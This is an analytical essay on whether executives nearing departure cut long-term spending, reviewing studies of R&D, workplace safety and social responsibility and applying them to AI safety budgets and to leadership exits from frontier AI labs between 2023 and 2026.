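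Companies can cut research spending without getting less from their research. Aktas and colleagues cite a study by Brav and others of companies targeted by activist hedge funds, which buy shares and press management for changes. Those companies reduced R&D spending, yet their innovation improved.

The higher profits are weaker evidence than they seem. Accountants charge research against the same year's earnings, so cutting R&D by 0.75% of assets will, on the usual definitions, immediately raise the pre-tax return on assets by 0.75 percentage points. The measured rise was 1.05 points, so most of it could be the direct result of spending less, regardless of how valuable the cancelled research was.

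Share returns rose by 10 to 14 percentage points, depending on the method. That result is harder to dismiss, since investors can see that R&D has fallen and can ask why. But in the example from Froot and colleagues, Company B lost market value when it spent more on research that its shareholders could not judge. A company that cut such research could gain value for the same reason. The study also follows companies for at most three years after the shock, which is too short to show the loss of a drug or chip that would have taken eight years.

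Aktas and colleagues looked for more direct signs of opportunism and found little. Accruals, which might have risen if executives had been inflating profits, did not rise significantly, and stock analysts did not lower their forecasts of long-term growth. The forecasts are weaker evidence, because many analysts did not know about the illness and may not have been able to judge the research.

Like the draft, the published version, *Reductions in CEO career horizons and corporate policies* (2021), reports lower R&D and capital spending, higher payouts and better performance. But it also reports that the affected chief executives' total pay and share-based pay both fell, whereas the draft reported no significant change in their pay. The fall in pay makes it less likely that they were enriching themselves before they left. It also complicates the horizon explanation, since an executive with less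 share-based pay has less reason to care about the company's future.

The published version also offers a new explanation for the better performance, an "internal tournament". When a chief executive seems likely to leave early, the executives below her compete for the job by working harder and running their divisions better. If so, some of the gains, and possibly some of the cuts, came from executives whose time horizons had not shortened but who wanted to show good results quickly to win the promotion.

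Even if shareholders gained, the cuts may have been harmful overall. *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism* argues that short-term pressure can discipline managers and raise a company's value while reducing its R&D. But research also benefits others, such as firms that learn from it, and cuts could leave them worse off.

### When executives can sell their shares sooner

An executive whose shares and options are about to vest has more reason to want a high share price now, even if she does not expect to leave soon.

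Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2013), in *Equity Vesting and Managerial Myopia*, studied 2,047 American companies from 2006 to 2010. R&D grew more slowly in years when more of a chief executive's equity was due to vest. When the amount vesting was high (the 75th percentile) rather than low (the 25th), R&D intensity grew by 0.11 points less. The difference is about $1 million of research a year, or only 2% of average R&D intensity. Boards had mostly fixed the vesting dates years earlier, so research prospects in the vesting year are unlikely to explain the pattern. But a board might have scheduled shares to vest when it expected to have fewer good projects, so Edmans and colleagues avoid strong claims about cause.

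Ladika and Sautner ran a cleaner test using an accounting rule, adopted in 2004, that would require American companies to record a cost for options they had already granted. To avoid the charge, 723 companies let the options vest early, which cut their chief executives' incentives from unvested equity by 78%. The rule took effect at different times depending on when each company's financial year ended, which has little to do with the quality of its research. Total investment, including R&D and capital spending, fell by $14 million at the median company that let options vest early.

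Voluntary exits then rose more among chief executives who would otherwise have waited longer for their options to vest. Those who left were typically in their mid-50s, and many went on to serve on boards or work in private equity. Because early vesting encouraged both the cuts and the exits, the cuts are not good evidence that executives reduce research spending because they are about to leave, although some may have decided to leave before making the cuts.

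### How strong is the case on balance?

The evidence that executives routinely cut research before an ordinary retirement is weak. The same correlations would appear if research-heavy companies hired younger leaders and replaced them sooner, and Cazier's result suggests that this explains much of the pattern. Any average effect at retirement is probably small.

The incentive looks real, though. Ladika and Sautner provide the strongest evidence that executives invest less when they can cash in their pay sooner, and people who respond to the timing of their pay probably also respond to the timing of their departure. Cuts seem most likely when an executive knows that her time is short and the board does not, or when her pay rewards this year's earnings and nobody can correct it. Aktas and colleagues found that R&D intensity fell by roughly half a percentage point, which would mean $5 million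 less research a year at a company with $1 billion in assets. Their study is the best direct evidence that a shortened career leads to cuts of that size, but it is a single study of 60 people in distress, and it found no harm to shareholders.

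## Would the same pattern hold for AI safety work?

Some AI safety work fits the horizon argument, but a lot of it either benefits the company too soon or mostly helps people outside it. Some studies find that companies spend less on things that benefit the public as their chief executives near retirement, while others find that they spend more. Most of this research also concerns people at the end of their careers, whereas leaders who quit AI companies often have decades of work ahead of them.

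### Which safety work pays late

A leader's upcoming departure can cause her to cut safety work only if the work would pay off after she leaves and she would have funded it if she were staying. If she is guided only by profit, her departure can't be the reason she refuses to fund work that mostly benefits the public, because she would refuse however long she stayed.

It also matters how soon people would notice a cut. A leader who cancels something that customers and journalists watch closely will take the blame while she is still in the job.

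The table sorts safety work by these features. Interpretability research studies what happens inside a model when it produces an answer, and alignment research tries to make models pursue the goals people want them to. The entries are rough judgements, and people in the field would dispute some of them.

| Work | When it pays | Who benefits | Would outsiders notice a cut? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
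| Testing before a launch | Weeks | Partly the company | Fairly soon, if the company usually publishes results | Outside evaluators assessing models from inside OpenAI (2026) |
| Security | Months | Largely the company | Probably not before a break-in | Engineers whom OpenAI moved to securing its systems after the Hugging Face incident (2026) |
| Interpretability and alignment research | Years | Largely the public | Slowly, as fewer papers appear | Anthropic's research tracing the steps by which its model Claude reaches an answer (2025) |
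| Preparation for much more capable systems | Uncertain | Largely the public | Hardly at all | Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from AI that matches skilled people at most mental tasks (2025) |

Testing before a launch doesn't fit the argument well. A leader who plans to leave in two years will still be there if a faulty model embarrasses the company soon after launch, so she has about as much reason to pay for tests as a leader who is staying. The same is true of most security work, although someone leaving in three months might put off an expensive upgrade if nobody would notice it was missing until a break-in.

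Interpretability and alignment research fits the pattern better, but only to the extent that it earns the company money. Knowing why a model gives false answers could help a company sell to hospitals and banks, and a leader who expects to leave soon might give up that future revenue. When a disaster would mostly hurt people outside the company, the company gains little financially from preventing it, so her exit date makes little difference to her financial incentive.

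Whether a leader supports preparation for much more capable AI systems depends on when she expects them to arrive. The work will look urgent if she expects them next year, but like a job for a later leader if she expects them in 2045. Two leaders with the same exit date could therefore make opposite decisions. An outsider who saw one of them cut the work couldn't tell whether she did it because she was leaving or because she thought such systems were far off.

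A departing leader may also cut testing because it delays launches. If two more months of testing would push a launch past her last day, she may lose the credit for the launch, and perhaps a bonus. Her exit then gives her a reason to skimp even on work that produces results within weeks.

### If AI progress shortens the wait

Fast progress in AI could weaken the horizon problem by bringing forward the benefits of safety research. In the earlier example, a $10 million project returned $4 million a year in years 3 to 7, and an executive who left after year 2 lost $100,000 of bonus by funding it. If the returns began in year 1 instead, she would recover $80,000 of that before leaving. AI systems that do safety research might shorten the wait further, for example by running in a week experiments that take a human team several months.

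But the prospect of such systems also gives leaders a reason to put research off. A leader who expects AI to do the same research for a tenth of the cost in two years may wait, even if she plans to stay for a decade. Waiting could be sensible, or it could be disastrous if the company needs the results sooner. From outside, the cut would look the same as one caused by a short horizon.

Neither change affects who benefits, so the externality would remain even if the results arrived next month.

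### Breakthroughs and good works

Cho and Kim (2017), in *Horizon problem and firm innovation*, used ten years of data on 681 American companies and found that those whose chief executives had short career horizons tended to produce fewer breakthrough innovations. Lower R&D spending explained only part of the difference. The rest may reflect the choice of less risky projects, which a study of R&D budgets would miss. Similarly, an AI company could keep a safety team's staff and budget while moving it from research on future systems to fixing faults in this year's product.

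Cho and Kim used chief executives' ages to measure their horizons, so Cazier's objection to the R&D studies may apply here too. Companies that pursue breakthroughs may hire younger leaders. Companies can also patent and sell most breakthroughs, so breakthroughs are a better guide to safety work that makes the company money than to work that mostly protects the public.

Evidence on corporate social responsibility comes closer to the second kind. The term covers what a company does for its workers, its neighbours or the environment beyond its legal duties. Kang (2016), in *Labor Market Evaluation Versus Legacy Conservation*, asked whether chief executives nearing retirement try to improve short-term results or think about their legacy. According to Joo, Georgakakis and Sidhu (2025), in *CEO career horizon and innovation*, Kang found that those who faced little pressure from the job market tended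 to reduce their companies' commitment to social responsibility. The reduction was smaller among those who were older when they retired.

If Kang's explanation is right, a legacy motive may not always protect long-term work. A chief executive with a good reputation can lose it by backing an uncertain project that fails, so caring about her legacy may make her cautious. Someone who has yet to do anything memorable has more reason to take the risk. An AI leader already known for a successful product might well have a reputation to lose.

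Two other studies also find less social responsibility late in a career or tenure. Chen, Zhou and Zhu (2019), in *CEO tenure and corporate social responsibility performance*, studied American companies from 1999 to 2013 and found that they performed better on social responsibility early in a chief executive's tenure than later. The difference was larger where boards were more independent and where chief executives could expect to stay longer. *Too Old to Bother* (2026) reports that French listed companies with older chief executives were less likely to engage with people affected by their business, and those that did engaged less intensively.

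Both results could occur without anyone thinking about leaving. A new chief executive may fund visible good works to impress the board and stop once she feels secure. Older chief executives may be more conservative, as *Too Old to Bother* also suggests.

Ortiz-de-Mandojana, Bansal and Aragón-Correa (2019), in *Older and wiser*, expected the opposite for investments that serve society. They argued that a chief executive looks further ahead when she has a shorter career horizon, a longer tenure, a larger stake in the company and less short-term pay. They tested this on investment in environmentally responsible technology, using 150 observations of American electricity generators over three years. Three of their four predictions held. Joo and colleagues count the study as evidence that such investment rises as the career horizon shortens.

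The type of spending may explain some of this disagreement. A wind farm still stands decades after the chief executive who approved it retires, and people can point to it. Most social responsibility spending goes to things like better working conditions, which few people will connect with one leader. If this is right, a departing AI leader would be keener to found a research institute than to pay for another year of careful testing. But these studies differ in many other ways, including the countries and industries they cover, so this is only a guess.

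### Patents in the oil industry

Joo and colleagues tried to reconcile the conflicting results by studying patents filed by 105 American oil and gas companies between 2003 and 2017. They compared two kinds of environmental patent. Pollution-reduction patents, such as those for leak-detection equipment, improve the existing business and pay off fairly soon. Renewable-energy patents, such as those for generators driven by water currents, are riskier and slower to pay off, and could eventually help replace oil and gas.

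Each company's score for a year is its renewable patents minus its pollution patents, divided by their sum. A company with three renewable patents and one pollution patent scores 0.5, and a company with only pollution patents scores −1. Joo and colleagues measured a chief executive's horizon as the years left until age 70, which averaged 12.3.

The relation with age was U-shaped, with companies leaning more towards renewables when their chief executives were young or nearing 70 and less when they were in between. The published coefficients imply a low point at about age 60, but they are heavily rounded. Joo and colleagues found no significant relation when they tested for a steady rise or fall with age.

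Joo and colleagues explain the curve by a change in motives. Early in her tenure, a chief executive wants quick successes that will impress shareholders and other employers, so she moves away from risky projects. Once she has established herself, a failure would do her less harm. As retirement approaches, she cares more about what she will leave later generations. They give the example of Ben van Beurden, who invested heavily in renewable-energy patents at Shell as he neared retirement age.

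The falling half of the curve also fits the ordinary horizon problem, and patent counts can't show which motive explains it. But they suggest that the same executive could respond to a shortening horizon in opposite ways at different ages, in which case a study that averaged over all executives would find no effect.

The effect is smaller than the paper suggests. Joo and colleagues report that companies led by chief executives with the shortest horizons were 3.16 times more likely to pursue radical innovation than those led by executives with average horizons. But their score measures the balance between two kinds of patent, not a probability. Their coefficients imply that a company led by a 70-year-old would score less than 0.08 higher than one led by a 60-year-old. Turning one pollution patent in every 25 into a renewable patent would raise the score by about as much.

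A higher score doesn't necessarily mean more work on renewables, either. Suppose a company files four renewable patents and four pollution patents one year, then two renewable patents and one pollution patent the next. Its score rises from 0 to 0.33, although it has halved its renewable patents. The study therefore shows how companies divided their environmental research, but gives little evidence of how much they did.

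Cazier's objection also applies here. Joo and colleagues controlled for industry and year but not for lasting differences between companies, so oil companies that were already keen on renewables might have hired or kept chief executives of particular ages. The researchers tried to address such problems by predicting each executive's horizon from American consumer prices and average body mass in her birth year, and average blood pressure in the year she turned 40. These measures depend only on when she was born, so they can't correct for a company's choice of an older or younger leader.

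The most serious weakness is that the horizon is measured as years until 70, which is just a measure of age. Expecting to leave would appear to have the same effect as growing older, or as belonging to a generation with different views about the climate. The oldest chief executive in the data was over 81 and had a horizon of about minus 12 years, which can't be how long they expected to stay.

Joo and colleagues repeated the analysis with 65 as the retirement age and found a U-shape again. This was bound to happen, because the change shortens every executive's horizon by five years and leaves the differences between executives unchanged. A more useful check combined age with time in the job and compared executives with others in their industry. It also produced a U-shape, but nobody asked the executives when they expected to leave.

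Boards and investors seem to make some difference. The late turn towards renewables was weaker where more of the independent directors held three or more directorships outside the industry, perhaps because these directors had less time to advise on unfamiliar projects. The curve was also flatter where long-term investors owned more of the company. Joo and colleagues caution that results from a single industry may not hold elsewhere.

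### What workplace injuries suggest

Workplace safety is probably the nearest industrial parallel to AI safety work. A company pays now for training and supervision to prevent accidents that may never happen, and other people bear much of the harm when accidents do happen. The best evidence is about pressure to meet earnings targets rather than leaders' departures, but it shows what happens to safety when managers badly want a good result soon.

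*Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) compared injury records with stock analysts' forecasts of each company's earnings. Companies that only just meet a forecast are more likely to have strained to do so, because even a small miss can be costly. eBay's shares fell 22% when it missed a forecast by one cent. The data covered 868 companies and more than 35,000 yearly records from individual workplaces, such as factories, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*.

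Caskey and Ozel report in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) that injury rates were about 12% higher at companies that met or just beat earnings forecasts than at other companies. At those companies, injuries were higher where managers had cut optional spending, which includes safety training and oversight, and also where each worker produced more. Caskey and Ozel think employees worked faster or longer to meet the target and took less care.

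Their study can't prove that the targets caused the injuries. A rush of orders could both lead to more accidents at a factory and help its company meet a forecast. But the link was weaker in heavily unionised industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation, and at companies with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. That pattern is hard to explain by a rush of orders, but it is what one would expect if managers skimp on safety more readily when somebody else pays for the accidents.

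For AI companies, the obvious counterpart to an earnings target is a launch date. The injury results suggest that even work with quick benefits can suffer when a deadline is close and the harm seems remote. This applies whether or not a leader is leaving, so cutting testing short before a launch would be poor evidence of a horizon problem.

Private equity offers a useful test of whether a foreseen exit harms safety, because private equity firms buy companies intending to sell them, often within a few years. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) studied buyouts of listed American companies between 1997 and 2007. It compared workplaces at those companies with others of similar size in the same industries, from four years before each buyout to four years after.

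Injuries fell 11% to 15% after the buyouts. Government inspectors also found fewer violations on surprise visits, which makes it less likely that the new owners were hiding accidents. The owners seem to have benefited, because the companies where injuries fell furthest were more likely to return to the stock market, usually the most profitable way for a private equity firm to sell.

A buyer can inspect a company's safety record and pay more for a good one, so an owner who plans to sell has reason to improve it, and θ in the earlier formula is high. A departing AI executive has less reason to invest in safety research if nobody can judge the work she leaves behind. She also owns a far smaller share of her company than a private equity firm does of the companies it buys.

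Cohn and colleagues found larger improvements at companies that had shown possible signs of short-termism before the buyout, such as close attention from analysts and shareholders who traded often. They call any conclusion from this speculative, since those companies may have differed in other ways. Replacing the chief executive didn't seem to help, since injuries fell less at companies where the new owners did so.

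*Is Public Equity Deadly?* (Gilje and Wittry, 2022) found that safety deteriorated in coal mines when listed companies owned them, mainly where productivity rose most. This fits the idea that stock market pressure can make managers trade safety for output.

*CEO Inside Debt and Employee Workplace Safety* (Wu, Li and Yu, 2022) is the closest study to the question of what executives can still lose after they leave. It examines "inside debt", the pension and deferred pay that a company owes its chief executive. Companies whose chief executives held more inside debt had fewer injuries, and the study also found some evidence that these executives invested more in safety. The pattern was stronger where workers' compensation premiums responded more to injury claims. A chief executive with a large pension still depends on the company's survival after she retires, so she has reason to avoid costly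 accidents.

AI companies usually pay their leaders in shares, which may give them less reason to protect safety than a pension would. A pension pays no more if the company doubles in value, but it may go unpaid if the company collapses. Shares lose value if the company fails but gain value if it succeeds, so a leader who holds them may accept more danger in return for faster growth.

### Do retirement studies apply to people who leave in mid-career?

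How executives behave before retiring at 65 is a poor guide to what a 38-year-old research director will do before she quits to start a company. By Joo and colleagues' measure, she has a horizon of 32 years, even if she has already decided to resign. Retirement studies would group nearly all such leavers with the executives who have the most reason to invest for the long term, and so would miss any horizon problem among them.

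*Corporate social responsibility and insider horizon* infers insiders' horizons from how they trade their own company's shares, rather than from their age. Insiders who keep buying or keep selling count as long-term, and those who often switch between the two count as short-term. Companies whose insiders had longer horizons did more for social responsibility. But insiders can hold shares for years after leaving the job, so this measures how long they expect to invest, which may differ from how long they expect to stay.

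Mid-career leavers also have to find another job, and employers seem to value a good social record. *Corporate Social Performance and Managerial Labor Market* tracked chief executives after they left. Those whose old companies had strong social performance were more likely to find another executive post, found one sooner, and more often moved to a larger listed company. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Can Socially Responsible CEOs Find Better Jobs?* (2020) adds that major environmental problems substantially increase a chief executive's chance of losing the job.

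Well-run companies may have both better social records and better chief executives, so employers could be rewarding general ability. The findings are still consistent with Kang's, and with Kalyta's point that the horizon problem is worst among executives who are retiring for good.

But employers can only reward what they can see. A leader whose model causes a scandal a month after launch will have to answer for it in her next job interview. Few interviewers will ask about an interpretability project that she declined to fund, and fewer still could judge whether it would have worked. The job market therefore protects testing, which a leader with a short horizon has the least reason to cut, much more than it protects slow research.

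Safety researchers are a partial exception, because they can take some of the benefits of their work with them when they leave. If a researcher publishes a way of detecting deception in AI models, she can use it at her next company, and it may help her get a better job. A long project that her old employer keeps secret is worth less to her once she leaves. A researcher who expects to leave may therefore favour work she can publish within a year.

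People usually plan a retirement years ahead, but a researcher might accept a rival's offer in May and be gone by July. She may not approve an annual budget in those weeks, so she has little opportunity to cut anything. The risk is greater if she spends a year or two expecting to leave but not knowing when. Her position is then closer to that of the chief executives whom Aktas and colleagues studied after an illness or bereavement, although probably few of them were looking for a new job.

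The late-career turn towards good works may not carry over either. Joo and colleagues attribute it to people looking back over long careers and wanting to leave something behind. A 38-year-old leader still has time to build a legacy at another company. Some AI leaders may feel a similar desire at any age because they believe their work could affect everyone's safety, but the oil industry results don't show how many do, or whether the desire grows once they have decided to leave.

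## Who has left the frontier AI companies since 2023, and what did they stand to gain or lose?

Most safety leads who have left frontier AI companies since 2023 do not seem to have controlled large budgets, while most chief executives who control them have stayed. The main exception is Demis Hassabis, who gave up running Google DeepMind in August 2026 after long discussions with his boss.

### The safety leads

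The table lists people who led safety work or closely related work. It gives the reasons they stated publicly, and dashes mark details that are not publicly clear.

| Who | Left | Time in post | Next | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and co-head of Superalignment | May 2024 | 10 months as co-head | Founded Safe Superintelligence, a start-up | A project that mattered to him personally |
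| Jan Leike, co-head of Superalignment, OpenAI | May 2024 | 10 months | Anthropic | Safety came second to products |
| Miles Brundage, head of AGI Readiness, OpenAI | October 2024 | – | Policy research outside the industry | More independence |
| Lilian Weng, former head of Safety Systems, OpenAI | November 2024 | – | Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up | To try something new |
| Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, head of preparedness, OpenAI | 2025 (post only) | – | Another job at OpenAI | To return to hands-on work |
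| Mrinank Sharma, head of Safeguards Research, Anthropic | February 2026 | – | – | To do work that fitted his values |
| Joshua Achiam, former head of Mission Alignment, OpenAI | July 2026 | 16 months as head | – | He could work on safety from outside |
| Johannes Heidecke, head of Safety Systems, OpenAI | July 2026 | 2 years | – | – |
| Chloé Bakalar, head of ethics, OpenAI | August 2026 | Under a year | – | – |
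| David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports | Autumn 2026 | 3.5 years at OpenAI | – | OpenAI was not careful enough |

Most of the OpenAI dates come from The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* and Expansión's *La directora de ética de OpenAI se va* (2026). According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, the Mission Alignment team promoted OpenAI's stated mission of making sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits everyone. AGI means AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work.

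Robinson does not seem to have led Safety Systems, despite the title that Mint's profile gives him. In an essay for The Atlantic, which Mint quotes in a later article, he said he had led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with each major launch. He oversaw reports for 12 launches and helped draft the company's preparedness framework, its rules for handling severe risks, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. This work was influential, but it doesn't imply that he controlled a research budget.

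The same is true of most people in the table. Achiam's team had seven members, and Bakalar was reportedly OpenAI's only dedicated ethicist, so neither had much to cut. Sutskever, a co-founder and chief scientist, probably had the most say over resources. Heidecke may have had some freedom to move people and computing time within Safety Systems, although nothing public shows how much.

Heads of safety teams seem to have lasted a little over a year in the job. Four stints at OpenAI have reasonably clear dates: about 10 months each for Sutskever and Leike, 16 months for Achiam and 24 months for Heidecke. The median is 13 months. It rises to 16 months if Sutskever and Leike, who led Superalignment together, are counted as one stint. Adding Bakalar, who had a title but apparently no team, to the original four lowers it to less than 12.

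These figures understate how long safety leads stay, because they leave out leads who are still in their jobs. OpenAI announced Superalignment in July 2023, so nobody could have worked there for five years by the end of 2026. Leike went on to lead alignment research at Anthropic, which a list of exits also leaves out.

Some of the stints were also short because of reorganisations rather than resignations. OpenAI disbanded Achiam's team in early 2026, but he stayed for another five months as "chief futurist" and left after almost nine years at the company. Heidecke had been there for about five years.

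Still, a lead who stays for 13 months will nearly always leave before a three-year research project produces results. This could have affected a lead's choices only if they expected to leave so soon.

### Executives with larger budgets

The next table covers senior executives and scientists. Companies don't publish who approves which budget, so the last column is a guess based on each person's title.

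| Who | Announced | Time there | Next | Likely control of budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mira Murati, chief technology officer, OpenAI | 25 September 2024 | About 2 years in post | Founded Thinking Machines Lab | Wide |
| Bob McGrew, chief research officer, OpenAI | 25 September 2024 | – | – | Research |
| Barret Zoph, research vice-president, OpenAI | 25 September 2024 | – | Thinking Machines Lab, then back to OpenAI | Own team |
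| Yann LeCun, chief AI scientist, Meta | November 2025 | 12 years at Meta | Founded a start-up | Some research |
| Two co-founders of xAI | February 2026 | Under 3 years | – | Unclear |
| Noam Shazeer, co-lead of the Gemini models, Google DeepMind | June 2026 | – | OpenAI | Model development |
| Demis Hassabis, chief executive, Google DeepMind | 5 August 2026 | 16 years since founding it | Chairman of DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet | Wide |
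| Jeff Dean, chief scientist, Google | 5 August 2026 | 27 years at Google | Founded Discovery Loop, a start-up | Unclear |
| Brad Lightcap, long-serving operations executive, OpenAI | 11 August 2026 | 8 years at OpenAI | – | Commercial work |
| Denise Dresser, chief revenue officer, OpenAI | 13 August 2026 | 8 months in post | – | Sales |

Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist* lists Murati, McGrew and Zoph as the three who left together in September 2024. The two August departures from OpenAI drew attention because they came within two days of each other, but a sales chief rarely decides how much a company spends on alignment research.

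OpenAI lost three other executives on one day in April 2026: Kevin Weil, its former product chief; Bill Peebles, who ran the video model Sora; and Srinivas Narayanan, who led technology for its business products. Kate Rouch, the head of marketing, stepped down to focus on recovering from cancer. Fidji Simo became a part-time adviser in July after her medical leave.

Not everyone left by choice. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) mentions reports that OpenAI fired three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

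### Exits at fast-growing companies

The list for OpenAI is long partly because the company has grown quickly. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports estimates from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks 20,900 technical staff through public information. Since 2022, the number of researchers and engineers has grown by about 97% a year at OpenAI, 152% at Anthropic and 27% at Google DeepMind. If a company doubles in size every year and loses the same share of its staff each year, its annual exits will be eight times as high after three years.

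Zeki also reports that in 2025, OpenAI hired 5.7 researchers and engineers for each one who left, Anthropic hired 22, and Meta hired 3.

We can estimate a rough exit rate from these numbers. Suppose OpenAI began 2025 with 1,000 researchers and engineers and grew by 97% over the year. To add 970 people while hiring 5.7 for each one who left, it would have had to hire about 1,176 and lose 206. Those departures would equal 14% of its average headcount for the year. The same calculation gives about 4% for Anthropic. Both results assume that each company grew in 2025 at its average rate since 2022, but actual growth may have been quite different.

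DeepMind's ratio of hires to exits fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. Slower hiring could explain this even if departures did not rise. A lab that loses 100 people a year would show the same fall if it cut annual hiring from 1,200 to 200.

Zeki also found that 13 of the 29 people who wrote DeepMind's paper on AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, have left. The paper came out in 2021, so that is only about 11% a year.

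Robinson's remark that he was among OpenAI's longest-serving employees after three and a half years also needs this context. At 97% a year, a workforce grows almost elevenfold in that time. Even if nobody had ever left, fewer than one employee in ten would have been there longer than he had. (Zeki's figure covers only researchers and engineers, so the share for the whole company may be different.)

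None of this gives an exit rate for leaders, because Zeki leaves out managers and executives. 智东西 counted 11 senior exits from OpenAI between April and mid-July 2026. That would be an alarming 22% of senior staff if the company had 50 senior people, but less than 4% if it had 300.

In June, six weeks before he gave up his own post, Hassabis played down Google's loss of AI talent. He told Albergotti (2026) that Google had the "biggest and broadest research bench" of any lab (*DeepMind Chief Demis Hassabis says Google’s still winning AI talent*).

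The other chief executives have stayed. Sam Altman has run OpenAI throughout the period, apart from a few days in November 2023 when its board removed him. Dario Amodei still runs Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta and Elon Musk runs xAI. These four probably have more power over safety budgets than everyone in the first table combined. If they have cut slow-paying safety work, they probably didn't do so because they were about to leave.

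### The reasons people gave

Four of the leavers objected to how their companies were handling AI.

Leike complained that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products." Altman partly agreed. He said Leike was right that OpenAI had a lot more to do, and said the company was committed to doing it.

Robinson criticised what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, looking for problems and improving the safeguards in response. He argued that it guarantees periodic failures and that these failures are growing as the systems become more capable. He wanted safeguards closer to those in nuclear power and aviation. He also wrote that, before companies build much more capable models, they need new science to ensure that models will make safe choices when nobody is watching. Such research is slow-paying safety work, but Robinson blamed its absence on an overconfident culture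 rather than on leaders who were about to leave.

OpenAI replied that it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring to catch bad behaviour earlier in training. It also said it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. These are reasonable answers to the complaint about carelessness, but they don't really address the request for new science, because evaluation and monitoring mostly bring quick benefits.

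Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that can improve itself. But he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He was worried about what the pressure to race would lead to. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* notes that Anthropic had recently promised steps to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict.

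Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and stayed there, shared much of Coxon's concern. He replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Criticism of this kind is therefore not just a way for people to justify leaving.

Alex Turner, who objected to military work, resigned in June 2026 after more than two years on DeepMind's safety team. He left after Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Turner had campaigned against the deal inside the company for months and had tried to recruit Dean as an ally. A Google spokesperson said more generally that talent moves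 regularly between technology companies.

Others gave friendlier reasons. Dean told The New York Times that his start-up might make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest, which is harder at a listed company like Google. Hassabis wrote that AGI felt close and that he wanted time to think about the big picture, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

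Heidecke, Bakalar, Lightcap and Dresser do not appear to have given public reasons for leaving. Heidecke left when a reorganisation put the safety teams under a research executive. He may have left in protest, but he may equally have lost interest in a job that had changed, or had a better offer. Tom's Guide warns that it would be unfair to assume a common cause for the whole run of exits without evidence.

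Leavers also have reasons to keep quiet. Many will want references, investment or a job from the people they are leaving. Zoph, for example, returned to OpenAI. Until May 2024, OpenAI also threatened in its exit papers to take vested shares from leavers who refused to promise not to criticise it. The company dropped the condition after it became public, and said it had never taken anyone's vested shares this way. Polite farewells to OpenAI from before then are particularly weak evidence that the person had no complaints.

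### What they stood to gain or lose in shares

Little is public about what individual leavers own, but Coxon is an exception. He told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that Anthropic's staff must stay six months before any shares vest and that he left after four. Waiting two more months would have given him shares in one of the world's most valuable start-ups, so it's hard to argue that he left for the money.

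Coxon said he no longer stood to gain from a higher valuation for Anthropic, but he still owns shares in OpenAI. Those shares might benefit if his warnings hurt only Anthropic. He criticised both companies, however, and a general loss of confidence in AI would cost him money.

The horizon argument requires that leaders know in advance that they will leave. Vesting rules can create that situation by giving people a reason to delay leaving. Suppose an executive decides in January to resign, but $2 million of her shares vest in June. If she waits, she spends five months making decisions for a company she knows she is about to leave.

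A stock market listing could have the same effect on a larger scale. OpenAI had confidentially filed for one by July 2026, and Ryan, in *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models*, reports that it was preparing for a possible listing in early 2027. Shares in an unlisted company are hard to sell unless the company arranges a sale, as OpenAI sometimes has. After a listing, insiders usually have to wait about six months before they can sell. An executive who decided in mid-2026 to leave once she could sell freely might therefore expect to stay about another year.

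But if her shares have already vested, she can leave now and sell after the listing. An executive who left OpenAI in August 2026 might be able to sell a year later, in which case she still had a financial reason to care how the company would look in August 2027.

This lengthens her horizon slightly. The executive in the earlier $10 million example sold her shares when she left after year 2. If she had to wait another year, investors would see the project's first $4 million of returns before she sold, and the share price would probably reflect more of the project's value. A one-year delay would do much less to help a research programme that takes ten years.

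Before a company lists its shares, new investors may dislike its spending on a large safety research programme with no obvious revenue, but a serious accident could delay the listing or lower the share price. A leader with a lot of unsold shares would probably favour visible precautions, such as security and testing, over research that investors find hard to value.

Google's leaders, by contrast, can usually sell vested shares at the market price because Alphabet is listed. The value of those shares depends mainly on advertising and cloud computing rather than on DeepMind. A DeepMind executive who neglected safety research would therefore lose little on her shares unless the consequences were serious enough to hurt Alphabet as a whole.

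### Offers from rivals and investors

Many people who leave one AI company soon join or start another. Zeki found that 60% of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind over the previous year went to Anthropic (25%), Meta (21%) or OpenAI (14%).

Current and former staff told Nolan that one attraction was the chance to get shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies go public. Others mentioned low morale, frustration at falling behind, and cash offers from Meta and Microsoft. Google has responded with large retention bonuses for some staff. It had previously paid more than $2 billion to bring in Shazeer and part of the team at his start-up Character.AI, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026).

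An offer of shares before a company goes public encourages people to join it quickly, because the shares may cost more later. That leaves them even less time to change their old employer's budget.

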